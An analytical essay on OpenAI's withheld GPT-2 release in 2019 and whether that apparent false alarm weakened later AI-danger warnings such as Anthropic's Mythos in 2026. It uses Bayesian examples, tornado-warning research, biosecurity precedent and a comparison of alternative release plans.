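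Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may also explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

Several safety researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees matters because an assessor may not know what to ask for until somebody mentions it. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the programme falls short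 of Altman's promise but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

Access does not guarantee a good assessment. Irene Solaiman, who now heads policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes.

Assessors with enough access can check whether a company has reported its test results honestly, whether a model can do what the company says, and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They could have settled much of the argument over Mythos by running it on programs of their own choosing and counting the confirmed flaws. METR's November reports did not cover that question, and neither do OpenAI's four pilots, which focus on how models behave and how well the company monitors them. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would also seriously hinder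 checking a warning about a model that OpenAI kept entirely to itself.

An assessor working inside a laboratory cannot establish what people outside it will do. In February 2019, an independent team at OpenAI could have confirmed that GPT-2 wrote as well as the samples suggested, and would soon have discovered that the company had no measurements to support its list of misuses. But the team could not have found out whether any propagandist would bother to use the model.

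## Did the episode make later warnings less credible?

The GPT-2 episode probably made later warnings slightly less credible to people who follow AI closely, but most of the distrust they express has other causes. Nobody has measured this effect. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics brought up GPT-2 within days, saying that the industry had raised this alarm before and nothing had happened. A false alarm does give people a reason to discount the next warning, but GPT-2 gives them a weaker reason than the critics suggest.

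### Whose trust, and in which warnings

Critics who compare AI companies to the boy who cried wolf rarely say which people stopped believing which companies. AI researchers, journalists, officials and the wider public heard about GPT-2 in different ways. Many researchers dismissed OpenAI's warning on the first day, so they had little trust in it to lose, and most other people saw at most a headline.

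The effect on credibility also depends on who gives the later warning. The GPT-2 episode gives listeners some reason to doubt a company that calls its own new model dangerous, because OpenAI did roughly the same thing. It gives them almost no reason to doubt a university scientist who warns that AI could one day cause human extinction, since the scientist has no model to sell and is talking about a different harm.

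The claim is that people who knew about GPT-2 believed developers' later warnings about their own models less than they would have if OpenAI had published the full model in February 2019 without mentioning any danger. Comparing trust in AI companies in 2019 and 2026 would not isolate the effect of GPT-2, because trust may have fallen for many other reasons.

No survey could directly test whether the episode made later warnings less credible, and nobody seems to have asked people about such warnings before and after it. The evidence is indirect: how much one false alarm should matter, how false alarms have affected other fields, the reasons critics give, and how officials have behaved.

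### What one false alarm should do

A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not occur. Suppose a listener thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be careful or a promoter. A careful laboratory issues warnings for 90% of its dangerous models and 10% of its harmless ones. A promoter issues warnings for 90% of its models, dangerous or not.

The laboratory warns about a model, and the model turns out to be harmless. A promoter is nine times as likely as a careful laboratory to make this mistake, so the listener's confidence drops sharply:

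chance that the laboratory is careful = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

Then the laboratory warns about another model. Before hearing the warning, the listener thought there was a 20% chance that the new model was dangerous. Given the listener's new opinion of the laboratory, the chance that it would warn about a harmless model is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82. The warning therefore changes very little:

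chance of danger = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.82) ≈ 0.22

Without the false alarm, 0.82 would have been 0.5 and the answer about 0.31. One mistake has removed most of the warning's effect, even though the listener has learned nothing new about the model itself.

In this example, a later warning that proves correct does not restore trust, because promoters and careful laboratories are equally likely to warn about a dangerous model. Trust recovers when the laboratory releases a harmless model without a warning, which a promoter rarely does. One such release would raise the listener's trust from 10% back to 50%. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper quietly in 2020, and AI companies have since released many models without calling them too dangerous for the public. But people notice a warning far more than the absence of one.

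The calculation also assumes the first warning was unqualified. OpenAI had called its decision "an experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right. A careful laboratory that warns whenever it is unsure will often raise false alarms. Suppose it gives hedged warnings for half of its harmless models, while a promoter still gives warnings for 90% of its own. After a false alarm, the chance that the laboratory is careful then falls to 36%, and a later, firmer warning raises the listener's estimate of danger to 27%.

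| Before the new warning | Chance the laboratory is careful | Chance of danger after the new warning |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarm | 50% | 31% |
| A firm warning proved false | 10% | 22% |
| A hedged warning proved false | 36% | 27% |

Hedging makes a warning less persuasive. A listener who was certain that the laboratory was careful would put the chance of danger at 69% after a firm warning, but at only 31% after a hedged one. A company that wants people to act therefore has a reason to leave out its doubts, and so does a headline writer. OpenAI's careful wording protected its credibility only with people who had read it. Anyone who knew only the headline "too dangerous to release" had received a firm warning, and could reasonably make the larger adjustment to OpenAI's credibility.

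Listeners also have to decide when a warning has failed. No known campaign misused GPT-2, but people later used stronger models for several of the purposes on OpenAI's list. Jack Clark, in a passage that Willison quoted in 2024, compared the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is still unlikely to get the timing right. A forecaster who is early loses credibility even if part of the forecast later comes true.

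The question of credibility applies only to the part of a warning that people take on trust, not to evidence that outsiders can check, such as the flaws that Mythos found and maintainers patched.

### Tornado warnings

Weather forecasters have worried about false alarms for much longer than AI companies have. Trainor and colleagues (2015) put the false alarm rate for tornado warnings in the United States at 74%. If false alarms destroyed trust as quickly as in the worked example, hardly anyone would still take shelter after a warning.

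There is evidence that false alarms do harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter used records of tornado deaths and injuries going back to 1986. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas of the country where recent warnings had more often been false. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* connects this result to the severe season of 2011. In Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80% of warnings were false, a local forecaster named Spann had "no doubt" that the false alarms had killed people, though this was only his impression.

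An experiment at the University of Washington supports the same conclusion. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested how false alarms affected people's willingness to take precautions against bad weather. According to PreventionWeb, a UN website on disaster risk, they found that false alarms contribute to people ignoring warnings. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people were more likely to trust and follow a warning if it came with a probability.

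This supports being open about uncertainty but only partly vindicates OpenAI's wording. The February announcement used the phrase "not sure" without giving a probability, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI thought the chance of serious misuse of GPT-2 was 5% or 50%. There was therefore no estimate to compare with what happened.

Other researchers have found less reason to worry. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States to compare what residents believed about false alarms with the actual record. They concluded that the fear that false alarms make the public complacent "may be overblown". Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, described the earlier research as incomplete and inconclusive. They also studied tornadoes that arrive without a warning, which can damage the reputation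 of forecasters who stayed silent to protect it.

These studies can't show how much the GPT-2 episode affected the credibility of later warnings. People in Alabama hear many tornado warnings from one public agency and can see afterwards whether a tornado came. GPT-2 was a single case, and many of the people who later heard about Mythos had probably never heard of GPT-2. The episode's effect should therefore be smaller than that of years of false tornado warnings.

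The National Weather Service, however, does not profit from predicting tornadoes, so people can attribute its mistakes to the difficulty of forecasting. An AI company may profit if people think its model is powerful, so a false alarm raises doubts about its honesty as well as its judgement. One suspicious false alarm might damage credibility more than several honest mistakes, but research on weather warnings can't establish this.

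### GPT-2 as an argument

People were doubting warnings about AI on other grounds well before Mythos, including what AI companies stood to gain. A 2023 article in The Conversation examined possible commercial motives behind the talk of AI destroying humanity. Sam Altman had suggested that the US government issue licences to developers it trusted. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, remarked that licences "are a kinda moat", meaning they would protect established companies from competitors.

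At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose spoke of "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. By that reasoning, each harmless release counts as a failed prediction, even if no one had predicted that the system would be catastrophic. GPT-2 is a better example than most releases because OpenAI did warn about that particular model. But it had warned about fake news and spam, which are far less serious than the end of the world.

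The clearest examples of people citing GPT-2 against a later warning come from 2026. Three days after Anthropic announced Mythos, software developer Joseph Crawford wrote in *Anthropic’s Mythos Moment Feels Familiar, and Not in a Good Way* (2026) that partial access and public suspense had made GPT-2 seem extraordinary, and that the same was happening again. He accepted that the danger might be real, and called software security one of the more credible arguments for taking advanced models seriously. Separately, he complained that Anthropic had made it harder for developers like him to connect their own tools to its models, and he thought companies should earn trust through stable products and clear rules.

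Crawford used GPT-2 as a reason to separate a model's capability from its presentation, which is a sensible response to a false alarm. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, the technology journalist Mathew Ingram described a more dismissive camp, which reasons that if a model sounds dangerous, companies will want to buy it and governments will want its makers to help regulate AI. He compared this to the fable of the boy who cried wolf, except that this boy also has shares to sell. That financial interest gives people a reason to doubt even the first warning, whereas the boy in the fable was disbelieved only after he had lied.

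Writers also used GPT-2 to make the later warning look more credible. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares the two and argues that the later warning had real evidence behind it. It cites the experience of people outside Anthropic to support the company's account. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said AI-written security reports had been so bad they were funny, until "the world switched" about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, wrote that he was spending hours a day on such reports. The article also quotes Simon Willison, who supported the restriction even though he thought calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz".

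Anyone who remembered GPT-2 could compare Mythos with it, and the comparison favoured Anthropic, at least on the evidence provided. Some writers mentioned GPT-2 because they disbelieved Anthropic, and others to explain why they took its claims seriously. A mention of GPT-2 in an article about a later model is therefore not in itself a sign of lost credibility.

Reporters also revived the old phrase and again attributed it to the company. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic said its model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it was "too dangerous to release". Anthropic's own wording was that it did not plan to make the model generally available. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had "declared" GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Seven years of repetition had turned OpenAI's hesitant decision into a firm claim, which makes the false alarm seem much more striking than it was.

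By June some of the scepticism no longer depended much on evidence. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, AbuAssar (2026), in *GPT-2*, posted an old article about the 2019 episode to an online forum. One commenter thought OpenAI's caution had been fairer than Anthropic's, because in 2019 nobody knew what programs that wrote fluent text would lead to. Another asked what a laboratory could publish that people would accept as genuine, and someone replied that it was "almost impossible". A few anonymous comments are weak evidence of public opinion, but someone who takes that view no longer judges warnings by their content.

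### Dario Amodei and the phrase

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had also doubted Anthropic's claims in April, made the most pointed version of the argument. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he described the June release as part of a routine: "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He traced the routine to what he called the original "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post", which he noted Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had helped write. Marcus said the three, who had since moved to Anthropic, had been running "literally the same play for seven years".

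Marcus is right that those three were among the seven authors OpenAI lists under the February 2019 post, and they later helped found Anthropic. The others were Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. But the post does not contain the phrase that Marcus uses as its title, and a reader could easily think Amodei wrote those words. It is fair to hold Amodei partly responsible for withholding GPT-2 and for how OpenAI explained the decision, but not to quote the headline as his words.

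The shared authorship strengthens the case for carrying distrust from one company to the other. The worked example involved only one laboratory. Suppose the listener now thinks there is an even chance that Anthropic has inherited OpenAI's habits, and would otherwise judge it afresh. The listener then puts the chance that Anthropic is careful at 30%, halfway between the 10% for OpenAI and the 50% for a laboratory judged afresh. Anthropic's warning raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to about 25%, compared with 31% if the companies had no connection.

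Marcus claims more than this when he says "literally the same play." Anthropic had released several generations of Claude to the public before it withheld Mythos. To show a routine, he would have to count those releases too, since companies that rely on alarm for promotion should have used it more often than once in 2019 and once in 2026.

The third step in his sequence is also weak evidence. Both companies had said in advance that they hoped to release such models, and later did. A developer who delays a model instead of abandoning it will eventually release it, whether the delay was sincere or cynical. Marcus called the safeguards "some guardrails" that Anthropic had "tacked" on, and it is more useful to ask whether they were adequate than whether the release took place.

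His post does not depend on GPT-2. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement and that the company was selling the model to anyone who would pay, and a reader who had never heard of GPT-2 could find both facts suspicious.

### Officials and employees

Officials did not treat the Mythos announcement as a publicity stunt. Three days later, Nolan reported that the model was causing a stir among policymakers and security experts. In June the US government restricted access to Anthropic's new models, which led the company to suspend them for everyone. In *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, Stan (2026) writes that the company went from a 19,000-word essay of warning to a "White House shutdown" in the first half of the year.

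The June decision shows that officials believed the models could be dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that they believed Anthropic. They acted on a report by Amazon's researchers, which they found more alarming than Anthropic did, and they could have done so without trusting Anthropic at all.

Warnings from inside the companies also drew attention. On 24 November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026) collects the reactions. Texas Democratic congressman Greg Casar wrote that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Hawaii Democratic senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until the next year.

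The lawmakers quoted were all from the party that did not control the White House, so they had an additional reason to demand action, and posting on social media required little of them. Still, despite the GPT-2 episode, they responded to a claim that models were too dangerous to release by calling for oversight. Casar wanted Congress to listen to the employees, who complained partly that their managers might put profit ahead of safety. Distrust of the companies made the employees' warning more believable to him, although under the cry-wolf theory it should have made all such warnings less believable.

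Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk at about 10% within a decade. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) dismissed both as "criti-hype", exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power. Jones fairly complained that journalists repeated the percentages without asking for evidence. But his list of past failures mixes warnings with boasts, such as Bill Gates's prediction in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's that people would soon walk on Mars. These failed predictions give readers grounds to distrust technology executives in general, but they were not false alarms because they did not warn of any danger.

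### Worry about AI and trust in its makers

Polls have repeatedly found that Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. That would be hard to explain if the GPT-2 episode had led the public to ignore warnings about AI.

These polls show that the public is worried about AI, but they do not show that people trust AI companies or believe a company that calls its own model dangerous. People may worry because of their jobs, their children's schoolwork, films, or news about computer attacks, or because they distrust the companies. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in the magazine Current Affairs, takes this last position. It considers AI clearly capable of catastrophic harm and asks why society gives "ruthless private companies" so much power over the future.

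The worked example shows that someone can worry about AI without finding a laboratory's warnings credible. A listener who has been through the false alarm might give the laboratory only a 10% chance of being careful, but already think there is a 50% chance that its next model will be dangerous. The laboratory's warning would raise that estimate to 52%. A pollster would record this person as seriously worried about AI, although the warning had barely changed their mind. Someone could also trust a company completely and feel calm because it had not warned them about anything.

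Researchers could measure the episode's effect by showing the same warning to randomly assigned groups, attributing it to GPT-2's developer for some and to an independent laboratory for others. Half of each group would first read about GPT-2. If that reminder reduced belief only in the developer's warning, it would support the exact cry-wolf claim. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, and it would miss the effect on people who became generally suspicious in 2019 but have since forgotten why.

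### A cause of distrust, or an example of it

The order of events in 2019 is the best evidence on whether GPT-2 created the distrust. Critics accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt within a day of its announcement, drawing on older complaints about industrial laboratories that oversold their papers and journalists who exaggerated them. OpenAI had not yet released the full model, so nobody could know whether the warning would prove false, and a false alarm can't explain that early suspicion.

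AI companies have since given the public new reasons to doubt their warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that almost any way they describe their work now sounds suspicious. People ask why they are racing to build AI if it will be as powerful as they say, and critics hear hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing" when they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up its development. Axios adds that the companies often see new models weeks before anyone else does, so they may be describing progress that outsiders can't yet observe. That explains why a sincere warning might sound absurd, but believing it would require more trust from the public, which now trusts the companies less.

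Quanta Magazine (2026) bases its case for distrust on GPT-4 instead of GPT-2. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had been repeating an alarming story about GPT-4 that closely matched the one in the model's system card, the document in which OpenAI described the model and its failures. But OpenAI had left out the human prompts and interventions that helped produce the behaviour. Quanta Magazine suggests that a company may volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". This omission is a more direct reason for distrust than the GPT-2 episode, because OpenAI left relevant facts out of its account, whereas its error in 2019 was mostly one of judgement.

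GPT-2 was an unusually convenient example for people who already distrusted the companies' motives. The story is short, its outcome is well known, and some of the people involved now run a company that issues similar warnings. OpenAI has since conceded much of the point, when Altman called the worry about releasing the weights misplaced. To people who were already suspicious, the episode looked like evidence from the companies' past conduct. It probably hardened some opinions, especially among programmers and technology journalists, who were most likely to remember it.

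If OpenAI had published all of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, Marcus could still have pointed to Anthropic's valuation, Crawford to his trouble with the company's tools, and Jones to his full list of failed predictions. But they and other sceptics would have lacked the one case in which a famous laboratory held back a language model for fear of misuse, released it nine months later, and saw no significant misuse.

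## Could the costs have been foreseen, and was there a better plan?

Critics pointed out most of the drawbacks of withholding GPT-2 within weeks of the announcement, and OpenAI's staff had expected some of them. Nobody could have known in February 2019 how long it would take to copy the model, or whether anyone would bother to misuse it. Given what was known then, a temporary delay was defensible. But OpenAI could have given researchers much wider access during the delay, using a method it had already offered to reporters.

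### What people could see in February 2019

In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) recalls that some early critics accused OpenAI of fear-mongering to get attention, and others suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI".

| Cost | Who raised it early | What OpenAI's staff expected |
|---|---|---|
| The decision would look like a publicity stunt | Academics, from the first day | A very bad reaction, though perhaps not this charge |
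| OpenAI would lose its reputation for openness | The "ClosedAI" critics | Some loss, since its Charter had already predicted less publishing |
| Researchers could not study the model | Researchers on Twitter, the EFF | No sign that staff had a plan for this before May |
| Others would soon copy the model | Lipton and an unnamed assistant professor at New York University | Copies, which OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement |

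OpenAI's staff had particular reason to expect others to copy GPT-2. Some of them had helped write the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. In a passage Shevlane quotes, the report said that researchers reproduce many new algorithms "in a matter of days or weeks", and that limiting the spread of a development would probably be difficult.

In 2019 the Partnership on AI was drafting questions for researchers deciding whether to publish. For one question, researchers had to imagine regretting the publication a year later and explain why. OpenAI could have asked itself the same question about withholding GPT-2. A candid answer in February would have included that people would suspect a publicity stunt, that others would copy the model, and that OpenAI had no measurements to support its list of misuses. OpenAI's policy team noticed the lack of measurements only in April.

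Such an exercise does little for public trust if the answers are secret. Salesforce used the Partnership's questions before it published CTRL, but according to Shevlane it kept its answers confidential and had the Partnership's staff sign non-disclosure agreements. The staff did not recommend for or against release.

Crootof lists ten things to weigh before publishing, including how likely a harm is, how large, how soon, whether anyone can reverse it, and what benefits people lose if the research stays private. In February OpenAI described the kinds of harm and some benefits of language models, but did not estimate the likelihood, size or timing of any harm. It could have offered rough guesses, such as a 10% chance of a documented propaganda campaign within a year. Readers could have learned from such guesses how worried the company was, and checked them later.

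### What nobody could know

The critics who thought a delay was pointless underestimated how long it would take others to copy the full model. They spoke of a month or two, but the first good public copy took six months. Nobody outside Google could have predicted that it would lend students the computing power they needed to make one.

OpenAI could not predict events much better than its critics could. On 20 August, it wrote that coordination between laboratories was "difficult, but possible", and noted that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. The Brown students published theirs two days later.

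Misuse was even harder to predict. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, argued that people learn how a technology affects society only after it has spread too widely to control. Shevlane sees staged release as an attempt to avoid this problem, because the developer can learn from a weaker version while still withholding the stronger one. That was a good reason to wait in February 2019, even though no misuse followed. But OpenAI could have waited and still given researchers access to the model.

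### What security and biology had already tried

Security researchers had argued for years about when to publish software flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the flaw after a set deadline, whether or not a repair is ready. In 2019 the usual limit was 45 days at CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and 90 days at Google's Project Zero. The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the flaw and the finder from keeping it secret indefinitely. GPT-2 had no maker who could repair it, but OpenAI could still have set a deadline. If the company had promised to publish the full model by a certain date unless specified evidence of harm appeared, it would have been much harder to accuse it of hoarding.

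Biologists had faced a more serious case in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. In December a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details of the method. Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing in full, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. The board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers, and both were published by the end of June. The biologists had an outside board to consult, which OpenAI did not, but they too had to improvise once the work was finished because nobody had built a system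 for selective access beforehand.

### Five plans compared

The scores below are judgements on a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 is always best. The hype effect is how much more attention a model gets, and how much more powerful it seems, when its developer calls it dangerous, so a 3 in that column means very little hype.

| Plan | Delay to misusers | Research access | Norm-building | Hype effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
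| Full release at once | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Silent withholding | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Withholding, with broad access for vetted researchers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Agreement with other laboratories before any announcement | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The plan OpenAI chose | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Releasing the full model on the first day, as was usual, would have helped researchers most, but it would not have delayed misuse or set an example of caution. Newspapers might still have covered GPT-2's story about unicorns, but they would not have written about a model its makers were afraid to release.

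Silent withholding would probably have produced the longest delay, because outsiders would have had neither the technical paper nor a well-known model to copy. Its score for delay is uncertain, since Google was already working on long-form text. The plan gets nothing for access or norms, because researchers and other companies wouldn't have known there was a model to study or an example to follow. It loses a point for hype because the secret could have leaked, and news that OpenAI had hidden a model it feared might have caused more alarm than the real announcement did.

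Under the third plan, OpenAI would have taken applications from 14 February and let a few hundred researchers use the full model through a website, while keeping the weights on its own computers. Researchers would have needed to control how the model chose each word, which the demonstration offered to the Grover team did not allow. A few groups working on detection would also have needed the weights.

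This plan scores the same as OpenAI's for delay. More people with access means more chances of a leak, but fewer people might have built their own models, as the Grover team and the Brown students did after failing to get the access they wanted. It gets 2 for access because some applicants would have been turned down and a website reveals little about a model's inner workings. It gets 2 for norms because one company would still have set the rule, although some of the critics would have taken part. Some hype was unavoidable because OpenAI would still have called its model dangerous, but independent researchers could have told reporters the same day how often the model wrote nonsense.

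Broad access could also have brought in people who knew about propaganda. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with detection, but no one in their field had "a clue" how people might use such a model to topple governments in East Africa. OpenAI worked with only a few social scientists.

The practical objection is that OpenAI was small, and a service for hundreds of people takes staff to build and monitor. It did not open one until GPT-3, in 2020. The same policy employee described that service as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". But OpenAI could already run a demonstration for journalists in February 2019, and it could have extended that to researchers on a larger scale. If it could not do so in time, it could have postponed the announcement, since the only pressure to publish on 14 February was its fear that Google would speak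 first.

The fourth plan has the best score for norms because several laboratories would have made the rule together. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggest that a coordinated explanation of such decisions could prevent public mistrust and confusion. A joint warning would have looked less like one company's advertising, but it would also have made GPT-2 sound more frightening, so the plan scores only 1 for hype. Its delay score is no higher than the others' because students could have ignored the agreement, and its access score is low because the laboratories would have had the model first.

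These scores assume that the laboratories could have agreed, which is doubtful. In July 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield published a paper on cooperation between AI companies. Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI* summarises its central condition. Let p be the chance that the other company cooperates. A company should cooperate when:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

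Here a is the value to the company if both cooperate, b if only it cooperates, c if only the other cooperates, and d if neither does. Suppose these values are 4, 0, 3 and 2 for a laboratory deciding whether to hold back a model. It should then hold back only if p, the probability that the other laboratory also holds back, is above two thirds.

Trust gets harder as the group grows. If each of the others is 90% likely to keep its word, and a single release ruins the agreement, the chance that three others all hold back is 73%. With four it is 66%, which is just too low. The field was far larger. Shevlane notes that nearly 500 organisations had papers at one leading conference in 2020, and that more than half the papers came from universities, where managers have little power to stop a researcher from publishing.

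OpenAI also had a reason not to consult its main rival, Google, about GPT-2, since Google might then have published first. But the Partnership on AI could have hosted its dinner in January instead of March. The guests would probably still have disagreed about reviewing research before publication, but OpenAI would have heard their objections before it committed itself publicly in the newspapers.

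The plan OpenAI chose gets 2 for delay because it held misusers back for about six months. It gets 1 for access, since OpenAI released the small model and formed a few partnerships, and 2 for norms, since two companies openly followed OpenAI's example and the Partnership on AI wrote guidance partly in response. It gets 0 for hype because coverage centered on the refusal to release. Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success" and argues that it would have been stronger if outside researchers had had a better way to study the model.

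Adding up the scores would be misleading, because a reader who thinks GPT-2 was harmless should ignore the delay column. But broad access scores at least as well as OpenAI's plan in every column and better in two, so it is the better plan however the columns are weighted. A reader could reject this result only by disputing the scores, most plausibly by arguing that several hundred users would have leaked the model.

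### Practising on a model that may be harmless

None of these comparisons settles whether OpenAI should have used GPT-2 for practice at all. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that people's views on publication norms depend partly on what they expect of future systems, and that norms may be worth developing early even if current systems don't need them. Spelled out, the argument for early practice has four premises:

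1. Much more dangerous models are coming soon enough for today's habits to matter.
2. Researchers and companies change their habits slowly, so they can't do it in an emergency.
3. What they learn from a weak case will help with a strong one.
4. Practising on a harmless model costs little.

OpenAI had good evidence for the first premise. Clark recalled in 2024 that its researchers had watched abilities jump as they enlarged the model from about 120 million parameters to 1.5 billion. They concluded that anyone could build more capable successors by continuing to scale up. They were right, but they expected serious misuse much sooner than it came.

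The bird flu dispute supports the second premise. It took a government board, two journals and an international meeting months to decide what to do about two papers, and they never found a way to share the details selectively. AI researchers had even less to build on. The machine-learning researcher Stephen Merity, whom Crootof quotes, said during the GPT-2 controversy that "none of us have any consensus" about responsible disclosure.

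The record on the third premise is mixed. In 2021 OpenAI also staged the release of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. OpenAI's staff had worried about surveillance, but outsiders found that they could use CLIP to steer programs that generate images. The policy employee told Shevlane that they had not given this use much attention before and that it was now informing their thinking. OpenAI had therefore learned something from staging the release. Other lessons from GPT-2 transferred poorly. Learning how to dissuade a student from publishing a copy is of little use once copying a model costs millions of dollars and competitors are doing it.

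The fourth premise is the weakest. Critics object that a developer who practises on a weak case loses credibility it will need for a strong one. Marcus, for example, cited GPT-2 to question Anthropic's credibility.

Defenders reply that credibility is no use to a developer that doesn't know how to use it. Suppose a future warning succeeds only if the laboratory has a working procedure and outsiders believe the warning. Without practice, there might be a 30% chance that the procedure works and a 50% chance that people believe the warning, so it succeeds 15% of the time. If practice doubles the chance that the procedure works to 60% but lowers the chance of belief to 40%, the warning succeeds 24% of the time. On these invented numbers, practice is worthwhile unless it cuts the chance of belief to 25% or less. If practice doesn't improve the procedure, any loss of trust makes the warning less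 likely to succeed.

Zvi Mowshowitz made the defenders' case in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that AI is improving exponentially, so people who refuse to act "too early" on effects they can already observe will inevitably act too late. He worried that readers would conclude from GPT-2 only that OpenAI had "looked silly", without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

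His argument justifies preparing early, but not every early precaution. Crootof similarly notes that caution alone would favour withholding every model for ever, because publication is irreversible and nobody can foresee every misuse. Early practice therefore needs a limit, such as the fixed deadline security researchers use.

A practice run also has to be described as one. People who know that an alarm was only a drill don't ignore the next alarm because of it. OpenAI did call its decision an experiment, but it opened the announcement with its concerns about malicious use. It could have written that GPT-2 was probably not very dangerous, and that it was holding the model back for a few months mainly to test a procedure. That would have attracted less attention and fewer imitators, and given critics much less to hold against the next warning.

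### What the participants have said since

Jack Clark has criticized the decision most harshly. In 2024 he wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with far better systems and with less serious effects than he had expected. In his view, the list had missed the most disruptive use of language models, which was producing low-grade text to make money online. He thought OpenAI had reacted to GPT-2's "shininess and novelty", which had clouded its understanding of the model.

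Beyond GPT-2, he said he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or pause development worldwide, because governments rarely give back powers they acquire. He now preferred a few policies that would be useful in any future, and he stood by the 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the abilities and effects of AI. He also argued that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls so fast, and the cost has kept falling. In January 2026, in a post that Willison quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests with a model that cost about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019.

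By June 2026 Clark was asking for more preparation. In The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), he compared the AI industry to a car with an accelerator but no brake, and said he wanted to "build that brake pedal" so that the world could choose to pause AI research. This is the same argument for early practice on a much larger scale, though he was not discussing GPT-2. It is consistent with his 2024 essay only if building the ability to pause is different from deciding to pause.

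Miles Brundage still defends the decision. In his March 2025 criticism of OpenAI, reported by Nolan, he was less concerned about the company's reputation in 2019 than about what it would do next. He thought its new account of GPT-2 required people who raise concerns to provide "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before anyone acts, and that otherwise the company should "just keep shipping". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. His warning is fair even if GPT-2 was harmless, because one unnecessary delay does little to show how much evidence the next one should require. But he did not address Clark's complaint that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its own list.

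Irene Solaiman's later work treats release as a choice among many degrees of openness. Innovators Under 35's *Irene Solaiman* (2023), a profile honouring her for the GPT-2 release, describes the trade-off behind that work: openness lets more people examine a model but also abuse it, while closed systems may limit harm but concentrate power. In 2026, commenting on outside evaluators at Anthropic, she stressed expertise and repeatable tests, both of which OpenAI had lacked for most of the misuses it listed in February 2019.

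The senior OpenAI employee whom Shevlane interviewed predicted in 2020 that within two years it would look "really, really odd" that researchers had released everything as open source. By 2022 most of the largest language models were closed, but Meta and then Chinese companies later published the weights of far stronger ones.

Connor Leahy, who gave up his plan to publish a copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that he had no good solution to the problem of risky research. But he said the system he had nearly taken part in, where people put every model on the internet as soon as it was ready and mocked anyone who hesitated, was "probably one of the worst systems" he could imagine.
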